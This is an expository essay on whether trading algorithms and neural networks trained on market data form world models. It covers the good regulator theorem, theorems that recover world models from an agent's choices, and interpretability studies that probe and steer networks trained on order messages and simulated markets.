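A program can also track a hidden state that has nothing to do with a firm. *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (Moret and Lillo, 2026) simulated an order book in which buyers outnumbered sellers, or the reverse, until the balance changed at a random time. A standard quoting formula that assumes balanced orders lost more money the longer each phase lasted. A market maker trained under these conditions, whose inputs included a Bayesian estimate of the current imbalance, made a profit on average. This hidden imbalance was only a property of the order flow, because the simulated share had no company behind it.

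In the Glosten–Milgrom example, the share's value depends on the company, but the program's single probability cannot show how. Suppose the share is worth 110, either because the company's new drug has succeeded in a trial or because a rival is about to buy the company for 110 a share. In both cases the informed customers buy, the next order is a purchase with probability 0.7, and after two purchases the program's probability that the share is worth 110 is 84.5%. If this number represents anything outside the program, it represents the share's higher value, which is common to both cases. Like Hayek's manufacturers, the market maker can set its prices without information about the cause.

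### Worlds that the data cannot separate

Rosas and colleagues have a precise way to describe what the market maker misses. They define an agent's interface as the probabilities of everything it might observe, given each sequence of actions it might take. Many different worlds can produce the same interface. In their example, a robot with a deck of cards can either move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck at each step. Its camera detects only whether the top card is red or black.

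With 13 cards, the deck has 13 × 12 × … × 1, or about 6.2 billion, possible orders, but the robot doesn't need most of this detail. According to Rosas and colleagues, it only needs to count the red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13², or 169, states. For example, if the deck has seven red cards and six black ones, and the robot has seen three red and one black, the next card is red with probability 4/9. But the two counts are enough only for the first pass through the deck. After that the colours repeat in the same order, so the robot would predict better if it remembered the order too. Even then it needs at most 16,383 states.

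Even with unlimited computing power, the robot couldn't tell whether a red card was the seven of hearts or the queen of diamonds, because both give the same probabilities for every later observation, whatever the robot does. It couldn't even tell that there was a deck of cards, since a computer producing colours with the same probabilities would look the same to it. These limits come from the robot's camera and the actions available to it. A better camera would reveal the suits, even though it would still send the robot only numbers.

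Rosas and colleagues apply the same test to histories. Two histories are equivalent if, whatever the agent does next, they give the same probabilities for everything it might observe later. For the Bayesian market maker, "buy, sell, buy" is equivalent to a single "buy" because the sale cancels one of the purchases, so the program can discard the difference without making its predictions worse.

The moving-average rule faces a more serious version of the problem. Suppose a share falls from 100 to 92 over five days because a fire has destroyed one of the company's factories. In another world, it falls by the same amount on each day because an investment fund needs cash and has to sell half a million shares, while the company's business is unharmed. The program receives the same twenty closing prices in both worlds and must send the same order. A cleverer program with only those prices could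 do no better than estimate how often each cause produces such a fall. If the prices $x$ are equally likely after a fire and after a forced sale, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{fire} \mid x)}{P(\text{sale} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{fire})}{P(\text{sale})},$$

so the prices leave the odds exactly where they were.

The difference between the two worlds matters to an investor. A price that fell because of a forced sale may recover when the selling stops, while the loss of a factory may reduce profits for years. If so, later prices will help the investor tell which happened, but the chance to buy cheaply may have gone by then. Other data could help the investor tell sooner.

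| System | Main input | What could separate the fire from the forced sale |
|---|---|---|
| Moving-average rule | Closing prices | Only a difference in later prices |
| Bayesian market maker | The direction of each trade | Nothing, because it allows for only two values and not for their causes |
| Profit-trained trader | Prices and facts about the firm | A later fall in the firm's profitability |
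| Order-message network | New orders, cancellations and trades | Possibly a pattern of orders typical of one large seller |
| Language-model trader | Text, including headlines | A news report of the fire |

A system may receive useful information and fail to use it, and the language-model trader could also read a false report. Still, the table shows that it matters little whether the inputs are numbers. The order messages are as numerical as the closing prices, but a system can use them to distinguish market states that look the same in closing prices.

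The "only numbers" argument can be repaired by replacing its false premise with a true one: a system cannot tell two states of the world apart if each possible input is as likely in one as in the other. This premise supports a limit that varies between systems, depending on how many states of the world their data leave indistinguishable, but it does not support the conclusion that trading programs represent nothing outside themselves. The limit is severe for a program that takes in twenty closing prices, but a person with only those prices could not tell the fire from the forced sale either.

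## Is a model of the world needed to trade well?

With good data, a program can model the market, but it might trade just as well without a model. If researchers could prove that every successful trader must have a world model, a record of profits would be enough to show that a program has one. They have been trying to prove results of this kind since 1970.

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that anything that controls a system as well and as simply as possible must be a model of that system. They concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment. People still cite the theorem for this conclusion, but the proof establishes much less.

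The proof involves three variables. $S$ is the state of the system, $R$ is the regulator's action, and $Z$ is the outcome, which depends on both. For a trading program, these could be the state of the market, the program's order and its profit. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if the outcome varies as little as possible. They measure the variation by its entropy,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log p(z),$$

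which is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state with two different actions that lead to different outcomes. It could reduce the entropy by always choosing the action that leads to the more common outcome, so a regulator with the lowest possible entropy never mixes such actions. It might still switch between actions that lead to the same outcome, but this only adds complexity. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always responds to a given state with the same action. Its action is a function of the state, $R = h(S)$, which is all that "model" means in the theorem.

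Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf course that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the putter's angle. The simplest regulator keeps the putter at one angle, say 63 degrees. That angle is the same wherever the hole is, but a constant function is still a function, so the angle counts as a model of the hole's location. Similarly, a trading program that never trades makes exactly zero profit every day. The entropy of its profit is as low as possible, and its action is a constant function of the market's state, so by Conant and Ashby's definitions it is a good regulator and a model of the market.

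The program that never trades also shows that a predictable outcome need not be good. A commenter in an online discussion of a proposed repair to the theorem made the same point with a regulator that does nothing and reliably leaves the streets full of garbage. Someone pointed out in reply that pursuing almost any goal can be restated as reducing the entropy of some variable, but conceded that the original proof does not work for that construction.

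*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. Information arrives in two stages, and the regulator must remember what it needs from the first stage while storing as little as possible. The second stage reveals which of many possible decisions it faces. If these decisions are varied enough, the best regulator must store exactly the Bayesian probabilities of the system's states, in some encoding.

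For example, suppose a trader watches the morning's orders for the share in the Bayesian market maker's first example, which is worth either 90 or 110. In the afternoon, somebody offers it the share at a price it could not have known in advance. If the morning's orders make 110 60% likely, the share is worth 102 on average, and if they make it 70% likely, 104. At a price of 103, the trader should refuse in the first case and accept in the second, so it has to remember the probability. It can forget everything else about the orders. If it had known that the price would be 95, it would only have had to remember whether the probability was above 25%. A trader that could face a greater variety of decisions therefore needs a more detailed representation of the market's state, although it still needs no transition model.

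### Acting without a model

Brooks, the roboticist who gave up on internal models in the 1980s, argued the opposite in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). His robots had layers of control that linked sensors to movement fairly directly, so a robot could steer around a chair without a stored map of the room. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises his position as the claim that all intelligent behaviour can arise from such loops of perception and action. An accurate model of a complicated environment is hard to learn, and a system that plans with a bad model plans badly. A system that keeps checking its surroundings avoids both problems. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) also notes that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model.

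Brooks's argument works well for some parts of trading. A program that needs the best ask can take it from the exchange's latest message, and a stored prediction would be less accurate. But the exchange's messages don't include how many shares a pension fund still has to sell, or what the price will be after the program's own order. Without a transition model, the program could still send a small order, see how the price responds and then decide on the next one. This is sensible as long as a mistake on the first order loses little money.

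### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues argue that Brooks's approach cannot produce a fully general agent. They proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a transition model, however its designers built or trained it.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. The probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, written $P_{ss'}(a)$, never changes. The agent always observes the current state and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

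The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine these sub-goals into sequences and call the length of a sequence its depth, $n$. They also allow either-or goals, such as a maintenance robot having to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent's failure rate, $\delta$, measures how far it falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest achievable probability. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must succeed at least 72% of the time.

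The proof uses either-or goals to reveal what an agent predicts. Suppose researchers want to know how likely a small purchase is to raise the price when the market is in a particular state. They give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways, both of which require it to make the purchase ten times, returning to that state each time. One way succeeds if the price rises at most $k$ times, and the other if it rises more than $k$ times. The agent's first action commits it to one of the two, so that action shows which result it treats as more likely. If the true probability of a rise is 0.3, the chances of each result are as follows.

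| $k$ | At most $k$ rises | More than $k$ rises | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than 1 |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than 2 |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most 3 |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most 4 |

A perfect agent switches at $k = 3$, which suggests the probability is about 3 in 10. An agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must switch there too, because the worse choice's chance of success is always less than 90% of the better one's. By asking such questions about every state, action and outcome, the researchers can reconstruct the whole transition model without looking inside the agent.

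Let $p$ be the true value of one of these transition probabilities and $\hat p$ the estimate. Richens and colleagues proved that the error is never larger than the following bound:

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error bound is about 0.75 at depth 2. This is useless, since a guess of 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5. At depth 50, the bound falls to about 0.11. Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$ has the same bound if it can handle goals of depth 442.

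The bound is much less informative about rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.01, then at depth 50 and $\delta = 0.1$ the error can be as large as 0.021, about twice the probability. An agent could therefore meet this standard without learning whether a crash has a probability of 1% or 3%, or whether it can happen at all.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour and asked them either-or questions. With questions of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates. However, the agents were programs that learned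 an explicit transition model and planned with it. The test therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but not that an agent without a built-in model would acquire one.

"Contain" also has a weak meaning in the paper's title. The theorem would apply to a huge table that listed a good action for every goal and history, even though nothing in the table would represent the environment in Li and colleagues' sense. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan or knows anything about its environment.

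### Short horizons and hidden states

The opposite is true for agents with only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is perfect at every goal it has to achieve immediately after its first action, its policy places no limits on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely any action is to succeed. Suppose a trader wants the price to be higher at the next step and can either buy or wait. It should buy if buying succeeds with probability 0.6 and waiting with 0.5, but also if the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.05, so an observer who sees it buy cannot tell which market it is in.

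The main theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. These two assumptions are especially unrealistic for trading. Cifuentes (2026) removed both in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. For agents that act partly at random, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because an agent with $\delta = 0.5$ could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin. The error bound is also looser. For $p = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of depth 101, it is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 in the original theorem.

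Cifuentes's theorem holds even if the agent cannot tell any of the states apart. The goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. In the proof, the agent makes one informed choice at the start and can then move at random until it reaches the states it needs. There is no limit on how long this can take, and Cifuentes notes that the theorem might fail if delay were costly, as it usually is in trading.

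If an agent's goals refer only to what it observes, it may not need to know the underlying probabilities at all. Cifuentes's example is again a world in which every state looks the same. A trading algorithm is closer to this case, because its profit is a number it can observe in its account. It has to represent the difference between a fire and a forced sale only if doing so would help it trade better.

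### What the theorems imply for the profit-trained trader

The profit-trained trader of Gufler and colleagues is very different from the agents in these theorems. Its only goal is to earn a high return over a single period. Its simulated market has infinitely many states, because prices and the facts about firms vary continuously. The market is not stationary while several traders are learning, since the result of an action depends on what the others have learned so far. A real trader would also break the assumption that every state can lead to every other, because it might lose all its money and have to stop.

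The theorems therefore do not prove that this trader must have a transition model. Gufler and colleagues calculated the best policy for a trader that fully knows how the simulated market works, and found that its choice depends on the public data only through a single number. This number summarises everything in the data that helps predict the next period's return. A trader that computed it and had a suitable rule for how much to invest would not need to forecast the firm's profitability or other investors' demand.

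But a network may learn a model that it doesn't strictly need. Estimating other investors' hidden demand, for example, could be a useful step in calculating the single number. Poor trading wouldn't rule out a model either, because an agent can learn one and then plan badly with it, as Richens and colleagues point out. Researchers have to examine the networks themselves to find out whether they contain a model.

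The language-model trader is closer to a general agent because it takes on whatever task its customer types. But applying the theorem to it would require measuring its failure rate on long sequences of goals in a market whose probabilities keep changing.

### Surviving a change in the market

A trading policy that made money last year may fail after a new regulation or a crisis. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied what an agent must have learned if it still makes good decisions after such changes. They define a causal model as a diagram of which variables directly affect which others, along with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Such a model can predict the effects of an outside change to one of the variables.

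In their theorem, the agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain. If it makes nearly the best possible decisions under a large enough set of changes, its decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its success. The model becomes more accurate as the decisions get closer to the best possible.

A simple market shows how decisions can reveal causes. Suppose that heavy buying occurs on half of all days, and that the price rises on 70% of those days and on 30% of the others. Good news may cause both the buying and the rises, or the buying itself may push up the price, and the data fit both explanations equally well. Now suppose an index fund begins to buy heavily on days chosen without regard to the news. The price will rise on 70% of those days if buying is the cause, but on only 50%, the average of 70% and 30%, if news is the cause.

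Now offer a trader a contract that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the price rises on a day of heavy buying. Let $q$ be the fraction of those days on which the fund is the buyer. If news is the cause, the chance of a rise is

$$0.7(1-q) + 0.5q = 0.7 - 0.2q,$$

so a good trader stops buying the contract when $q$ passes one half. If buying is the cause, it never stops. An observer who knows only the trader's decisions can therefore work out which explanation is right. Richens and Everitt's proof uses tipping points like this one to reconstruct the full causal model, including relations between variables that the agent cannot observe.

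The theorem also implies a limit on training. The original data on buying and prices are the same under both explanations, so no method that uses only those data can produce a trader that responds correctly to the index fund in both cases. The trader would need more data, such as the news itself or the results of experimental orders, or its designers would have to build in an assumption about the cause.

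Few traders need to survive every possible change. Moret and Lillo's market maker coped with shifts between buying and selling pressure using only an estimate of one hidden state, not a causal model of the whole market. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle fewer kinds of change to reveal less complete causal knowledge. Firms can also retrain a program after the market changes, a possibility the theorem excludes. Or the program can stop trading, which prevents losses but does not count as robust if a better policy would have made money.

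The theorem does not cover a trader large enough to move prices, because it assumes that the agent's decisions do not affect the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended, since this assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. The later theorem on general agents allows actions to change the environment but requires the transition probabilities to stay fixed, so it does not cover a large trader in a changing market either.

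In a fixed market, such a trader can learn to allow for its own price impact by trial and error, because the returns it learns from already include the effect of its orders. Gufler and colleagues' traders invested a smaller fraction of their money in a share when they had more of it, as the best policy requires. When many of them learned at once, they did less well and reduced this fraction too little as their wealth grew. Each trader's experiments added noise to the price, and no trader could separate its own effect on the price from the others'.

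The best fraction also depends on how many other traders are competing. A trader that has learned only the right fraction for its current market would have to learn a new one if half of its competitors left. If it had a transition model that included how prices respond to orders and how that response depends on the competition, it could calculate the new fraction before placing its next order.

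## What has been found inside neural networks trained on market data?

Researchers cannot tell from theory alone what a network will learn from market data, so they have to examine trained networks. For a long time they mainly studied how a network's output depended on its input. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues built a network to forecast whether a London share price would rise, fall or stay about the same. It was right 70% of the time at its shortest horizon, and nearly 69% of the time on five shares that were not in its training data. They concluded that order books have "universal features" that the network had learned. To find out what the forecasts depended on, they altered parts of the input and measured the change in the output. This test shows which prices and quantities matter to a forecast, but not what the network computes from them to reach it.

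Studying how a network's forecasts depend on its inputs is sometimes enough to replace it with a simple formula. Naviglio and Lillo (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics*, trained a network on recent price changes and trades, then calculated how much each input contributed to each forecast. Recent purchases raised the forecast price, but by less than in proportion to their size. The network forecast a move in the direction of the last trade if that trade had left the price unchanged, and a weaker move or a reversal if the price had already moved. A short formula built from these patterns forecast about as well as the network, though the network may compute its forecasts quite differently.

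Three studies published in 2026 examined internal activity instead, using probes that researchers had already tried on networks trained on board games and language.

### Order flow in a network that never receives the order book

Mohl and colleagues tested their order-message network, which has 8.2 million adjustable weights, on 2,014 stretches of order messages for Google's shares from January 2026, the month after its training data ended. The network receives the messages but not the order book, so it is like someone who hears the moves of a chess game read aloud, starting in the middle.

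The main quantity they looked for was order-flow imbalance, the net buying or selling pressure at the best prices over a stretch of recent orders. It is

$$\text{OFI} = \sum_n \left(e_n^b - e_n^a\right),$$

where $e_n^b$ is the change in the number of shares wanted at the best bid after message $n$, and $e_n^a$ is the change in the number on offer at the best ask. (If the best bid rises, all the shares wanted at the new price count as an increase. If it falls, all those wanted at the old price count as a decrease. The ask works the other way round.) Suppose one trader adds a bid for 200 shares at the best price, a second buys 150 of the 400 shares on offer at the best ask, and a third cancels a bid for 100 shares. The imbalance is 200 + 150 − 100 = 250 shares, which indicates net buying pressure. Prices tend to follow this quantity over short periods, so traders often use it in forecasts.

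A linear probe of the network's internal activity accounted for 59% of the variation in the imbalance over the last 500 messages ($R^2 = 0.59$).

Each layer stores 65,536 numbers, and with only 2,014 examples a probe could find some combination of them that fits almost anything. Mohl and colleagues therefore penalised large weights in the probe and scored it only on days they had not used to fit it. In a stricter test, they fitted the probe to earlier days and scored it on later ones, and the $R^2$ was still 0.53.

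For comparison, they ran the same probe on an untrained network, and they also tried to predict each quantity from the order book itself.

| Quantity | Trained network | Untrained network | Order book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-flow imbalance | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Volume of shares traded | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Volatility | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Spread | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.49 (book from about 500 messages earlier) |
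| Total shares waiting near the best prices | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.64 (book from about 500 messages earlier) |

The current order book is a poor guide to the imbalance because it shows which orders are waiting now, not how orders came and went. The network's activity does carry a record of that recent history, but its record of the book is less complete. An out-of-date copy of the book was a better guide to the number of waiting shares than the network was, because many orders had been waiting since before the 500 messages began and did not appear in them.

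The network's design let Mohl and colleagues trace the stored imbalance back to the messages that produced it. Training had given the network a longer memory. In the trained network, the newest message contributed only 7% of the imbalance, and the last 56 messages contributed half. In the untrained network, a single message supplied 51% of what the probe read, and the last five supplied 89%.

This finding also exposes a weakness in the untrained network as a control. It retains almost nothing beyond a few messages, so it cannot keep a total over 500 of them, however easy that total is to compute. A harder test would be to fit a probe to simple totals computed from the messages themselves, such as shares bought minus shares sold, but Mohl and colleagues' controls don't include one. Li and colleagues' "learned" condition requires this kind of comparison, although they accept a random network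 instead when the input and the internal activity differ greatly in size. The order-message network passes that substitute test, so training clearly had an effect, but the network may have learned to do little more than add up signed quantities.

The result also extends to other shares, though unevenly. The $R^2$ for imbalance was between 0.26 and 0.60 for six of the eight companies in the training data and for two companies outside it, JPMorgan and Oracle. It was close to zero for Meta and Microsoft. A few extreme bursts of orders account for much of the variation there, and large errors weigh heavily in $R^2$ because they are squared. When Mohl and colleagues used the probe only to rank the stretches from most selling to most buying, its $R^2$ was at least 0.4 for every share.

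### Steering the forecasts

To test whether the network uses the imbalance, Mohl and colleagues averaged its activity over the third of stretches with the most selling pressure, and again over the third with the most buying pressure. They then shifted its activity in all 13 layers, in the direction from the first average to the second or the reverse, staying within the range that real messages produce. The network's probability that the next message would be a buy was 0.42 with the strongest push towards selling and 0.61 with the strongest push towards buying.

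For comparison, they made 30 other directions the same way, but first shuffled the labels so that the "buying" and "selling" stretches were random groups. Pushes of equal size along these directions left the buy probability unchanged on average, and none changed it as much as the real direction did. Steering along the direction for trading volume had a larger effect. The probability that the next message would report a trade rose from 0.2% to 9%.

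The imbalance therefore meets Li and colleagues' causal condition, since changing it alters one aspect of the output in the expected way. It is less clearly emergent in their sense. The training objective does not include imbalance, so the task did not directly require the network to track it. But the forecasts vary with the imbalance, so they contain some information about it. Nobody has checked how well a simple function could recover the imbalance from the forecasts alone.

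Mohl and colleagues then let the steered network generate 50 messages and fed them to a program that matches orders as an exchange does. Steering towards heavy trading raised the median number of shares traded from 25 to 187, and steering away from it cut the median to 1. Steering towards selling produced more selling, but steering towards buying had no clear effect on the orders. Whether the network was steered towards selling or buying, the price stayed within the range that the shuffled directions produced. Steering towards high volatility didn't make the generated prices more volatile, although it had made the network's forecast of the next price much less certain.

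In a real market, sustained selling uses up the waiting bids and the price falls. A network with a good transition model should reproduce this whole sequence when researchers push its activity towards selling, but the generated messages reproduced only the beginning. This is weak evidence against such a model, because random variation between generated streams could hide a small effect, and Mohl and colleagues treat the test as secondary for that reason. They have shown that the stored imbalance affects the network's forecast of the next message, but not that the network can forecast the consequences through to the price.

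### The mix of traders in a simulated market

Nobody has a full record of who was behind the orders in a real market, so researchers can't check whether a network has inferred it. In the J.P. Morgan paper *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?*, Acero (2026) avoided this problem by training networks on simulated markets, where the researcher sets the hidden facts. The networks have the same general design as the language model GPT-2.

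One of the simulated markets contains four kinds of trader. Noise traders act at random. Momentum traders buy if the price has risen over the last 50 messages and sell if it has fallen, while mean-reverting traders do the opposite. A market maker keeps both buy and sell offers open. Each run has its own mix of the four. The network receives only the messages, with no labels showing which kind of trader sent them, and its only task is to predict the next token.

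Acero scored the forecasts by their loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 nats and 25% gives 1.39 nats, so lower is better.

In the simplest market, which has no distinct kinds of trader, each message is a random draw with fixed but unknown probabilities. Acero could therefore calculate the exact Bayesian forecast, which is the best possible without knowing those probabilities. The network, unlike the Bayesian market maker, was not programmed with Bayes' rule. Even so, after 512 messages its average loss was within 0.00034 nats of the Bayesian forecast's, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

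An exact Bayesian forecast is too hard to compute for the market with four kinds of trader, so Acero compared the network with an "oracle", a forecast that uses everything in the simulator, including the true mix of traders. The network's loss was 0.011 nats higher than the oracle's. Acero regards this gap as unavoidable because the network has to infer information that the oracle is given. That is plausible for such a small gap, but this comparison is less direct than the one possible in the simplest market.

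Acero then looked for the hidden settings inside the networks. The study used two controls, an untrained network and a linear function of 22 summary statistics calculated from the same messages. Mohl and colleagues' study lacked the second. The table gives the $R^2$ of each method after 512 messages. Its last two rows come from a different simulated market, in which each message temporarily makes further messages more likely, so activity comes in bursts.

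| Hidden setting | Trained network | Untrained network | Summary statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of momentum traders | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Weight of the market maker | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| How quickly bursts fade | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Average rate of messages | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The two highest scores are the least informative. An active market maker keeps the spread narrow. The spread averaged 1 tick (the smallest allowed price step) in the third of runs with the most market making and 17.4 ticks in the third with the least. Anything that roughly preserves the spread, even an untrained network, therefore carries information about the market maker. Momentum traders are harder to detect because their individual orders look like anyone else's, and only the timing distinguishes them. After 32 messages, the trained network's $R^2$ for their share was 0.59, against 0.26 for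 the comparison method.

This is the strongest result of the three studies on the "learned" condition, because the network did far better than a reasonable set of simple calculations on the same input. Statistics chosen with momentum traders in mind might narrow the gap. The representation is probably emergent too, since the network only had to predict tokens, but Acero did not try to read the mix from the forecasts.

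The causal condition remains untested. Acero did no steering, and argues instead that the network could not produce forecasts this close to the best possible without using information about the hidden settings. This is a good argument that the network uses such information somewhere, but the probe could be reading a second copy that has no effect on the output. Acero leaves experiments that would settle this to future work.

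### A summary of the data or a hidden cause

The difference between the quantities in these two studies matters more than the size of the scores. Order-flow imbalance summarizes what has already happened in the data. Anyone with the opening order book and a complete list of messages can calculate it by arithmetic, without knowing who was trading or why.

The mix of traders affects the messages a market produces. The same messages could come from a market with many momentum traders or, by chance, from one with few, so a system can only estimate the mix from the messages.

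Suppose two streams of trades each contain ten purchases and ten sales of 100 shares each. If nothing else happens at the best prices, the imbalance is zero in both, even if the trades follow different patterns. Purchases after price rises and sales after falls are evidence of momentum traders, while the reverse pattern is evidence of mean-reverting traders.

Bayes' rule gives the strength of such evidence. Suppose that a market is equally likely to have many momentum traders or few. If it has many, 75% of the trades that follow a rise are purchases, and if it has few, 55% are. After eight purchases in ten such trades,

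$$P(\text{many} \mid \text{8 of 10}) = \frac{0.75^8 \times 0.25^2}{0.75^8 \times 0.25^2 + 0.55^8 \times 0.45^2} \approx 79\%.$$

Even this perfect calculation leaves a 21% chance that the market has few momentum traders. It also requires knowing how often purchases follow price rises in each kind of market, which the ten trades don't show. A person has to supply those figures, or a network has to learn them from other markets.

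Acero's experiment on the variety of training data is consistent with this. Using the market with bursts, Acero kept the amount of training data fixed at 400 million tokens and varied the number of settings it came from. A network trained on a single setting had a loss of 3.57 nats on new settings, only slightly better than the 3.97 from giving equal probability to all 53 possible tokens. With 256 settings, the loss fell to 1.34, about as good as with unlimited variety. The $R^2$ for how quickly bursts fade also rose, from 0.32 to 0.59, which makes sense because estimating the setting can't reduce the training loss when there is only one.

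The distinction between summarizing the messages and estimating their hidden cause is less sharp inside a network than in the world. Everything a network computes is a function of its input, so its estimate of the mix of traders is also a summary of the messages. But while better arithmetic could remove any error in a stored imbalance, an estimate of a hidden cause can be wrong even when the network has calculated perfectly.

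A number that summarizes the data can also be evidence of something hidden. The Bayesian market maker's purchases minus sales are a count of past trades, and they also determine its probability that the share is worth 110. The imbalance inside the order-message network might similarly be evidence of a hidden cause, such as a pension fund selling half a million shares in small pieces. Mohl and colleagues didn't test for this, and their real data came with no record of the true causes to test against. A forced sale and a factory fire could both produce a long run of selling pressure, and their results don't show whether the network's activity would differ between the two.

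They found that training gave the order-message network a running account of recent trading, which affects its forecasts. It is reasonable to suspect that such a network also estimates some hidden features of the market, since a similar objective led to such estimates in Acero's simulation. But real markets may not contain anything as tidy as four kinds of trader in a fixed mix. Acero applied the probe for the mix to real messages from one day on the Nasdaq exchange in 2012 and got estimates that varied over the day. The probe would have produced numbers for the four kinds whether or not they existed, and Acero describes the exercise as "not a validated measurement".

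### Hidden volatility

Volatility is another hidden cause in Huang and Wang's simulated market, because a 1% return can occur on an ordinary day in a turbulent market or an unusual day in a calm one. Their small networks represented volatility well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.91 for a transformer, the design behind most language models, and 0.90 for a simpler network that handled each asset separately.

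The transformer did most of the work by applying a linear function to the past returns and then rescaling the resulting list of numbers to a standard length. Rescaling the raw returns, without the linear step, gave an $R^2$ of about zero. At first sight it is odd that rescaling helps at all, because it ought to destroy information about size. It works if the linear step also adds a constant. Suppose that this step turns a single return $r$, in per cent, into the pair $(r, 1)$. Rescaling the pair to length 1 turns its second number into

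$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{r^2 + 1}},$$

which is 0.89 for a return of +0.5 or −0.5 and 0.32 for a return of +3 or −3. The second number now shows the size of the return and ignores its direction, as a measure of volatility should. Huang and Wang's formula for the filter omits the constant, but some such term is necessary, because otherwise reversing every return would reverse every rescaled number while volatility stayed the same.

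The networks' forecasts did not always reflect everything the networks had computed. When Huang and Wang trained the transformer to minimise squared errors, a probe read volatility from its last layer with an $R^2$ of 0.88, while the network's own output step tracked it with an $R^2$ of only 0.75. Replacing that output step with the probe reduced the average absolute error of the forecasts by 0.7% to 5.3%, depending on the network and the market.

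The high scores depended on a very artificial market. In the main experiments, each disturbance to volatility kept 99.9999% of its strength from one day to the next, so it would take about 1,900 years to fade by half. When Huang and Wang reduced this to 99.99%, still a half-life of 19 years, the $R^2$ dropped to 0.29. Bursts of volatility in real markets fade much faster than that. The study shows how a small network can extract a hidden state from noisy returns, but it gives little evidence of how well one would do with real prices.

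### A perfect score that came from the labels

Real prices bring a further danger, because researchers have to define the hidden state themselves. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, trained a network on about 21 years of daily data for large US companies. They used a statistical model to label each day as belonging to a rising, falling or sideways market. An earlier version of their work reported that features inside the network identified these labels with an F1 score of 1.00. (F1 combines how many cases a method finds with how many of its answers are right, and 1 is perfect.)

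The perfect score meant almost nothing because the experiment had two flaws. The statistical model had calculated the labels from four variables, three of which were among the network's inputs, and part of the training had rewarded the network for identifying the label. The first flaw casts doubt on whether the result meets Li and colleagues' "learned" condition, and the second on whether it meets their "emergent" condition. When Roy and colleagues removed both flaws, the score fell to 0.398. A simple statistical method applied directly to the inputs scored 0.435, and an untrained network scored 0.364. With only one of the flaws present, scores were no higher than about 0.40, so the perfect score required both.

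Roy and colleagues also tested whether the active features in the network's last layer had a causal effect on its forecasts of returns. Deleting them made the forecasts much worse, while deleting the same number of random features made almost no difference. But even before any deletion, the forecasts were slightly worse than guessing the average return every time, so features can affect a network's output without making it accurate. Roy and colleagues withdrew all five findings of the earlier version.

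Mohl and colleagues avoided these two flaws because their network received neither the order book nor any training signal about imbalance. Acero, and separately Huang and Wang, could check their probes against hidden states they had set themselves.

### Predicting orders is not trading

None of the networks in the three main studies trades for profit, and what they represent may be of limited use to a trader. Mohl and colleagues fitted a linear function to the order-message network's activity to forecast the change in Google's mid-price over the next 25 messages. It accounted for 4% of the variation, compared with 3.6% when they applied the same method to the visible order book. When the price moved, the network-based forecast got the direction right 61.2% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the order book. By 500 messages ahead, the network-based forecasts were no better than chance.

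Being right 61.2% of the time is not enough to make a profit. If all moves were the same size, a trader who followed these forecasts would gain 61.2% − 38.8% = 22.4% of a move on an average trade. Buying at the ask and selling at the bid costs one spread, so the moves would have to be about four and a half times as large as the spread to break even. Over the shortest horizons, the price usually doesn't move. Zhang and colleagues' network earned steady profits in a trading simulation, but it traded at the mid-price and paid no fees.

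A trader also has to allow for the effect of its own orders. The order-message network learned only from other people's orders, so it could predict too large a rise after an uninformed purchase. A researcher could test this in Acero's simulated markets by inserting an extra trader and measuring how the price responds, but Acero also leaves that to later work. The network trained on the four kinds of trader already had trouble when it generated its own stream of messages, as small errors built up until its typical spread was about 5 ticks away from the simulator's.

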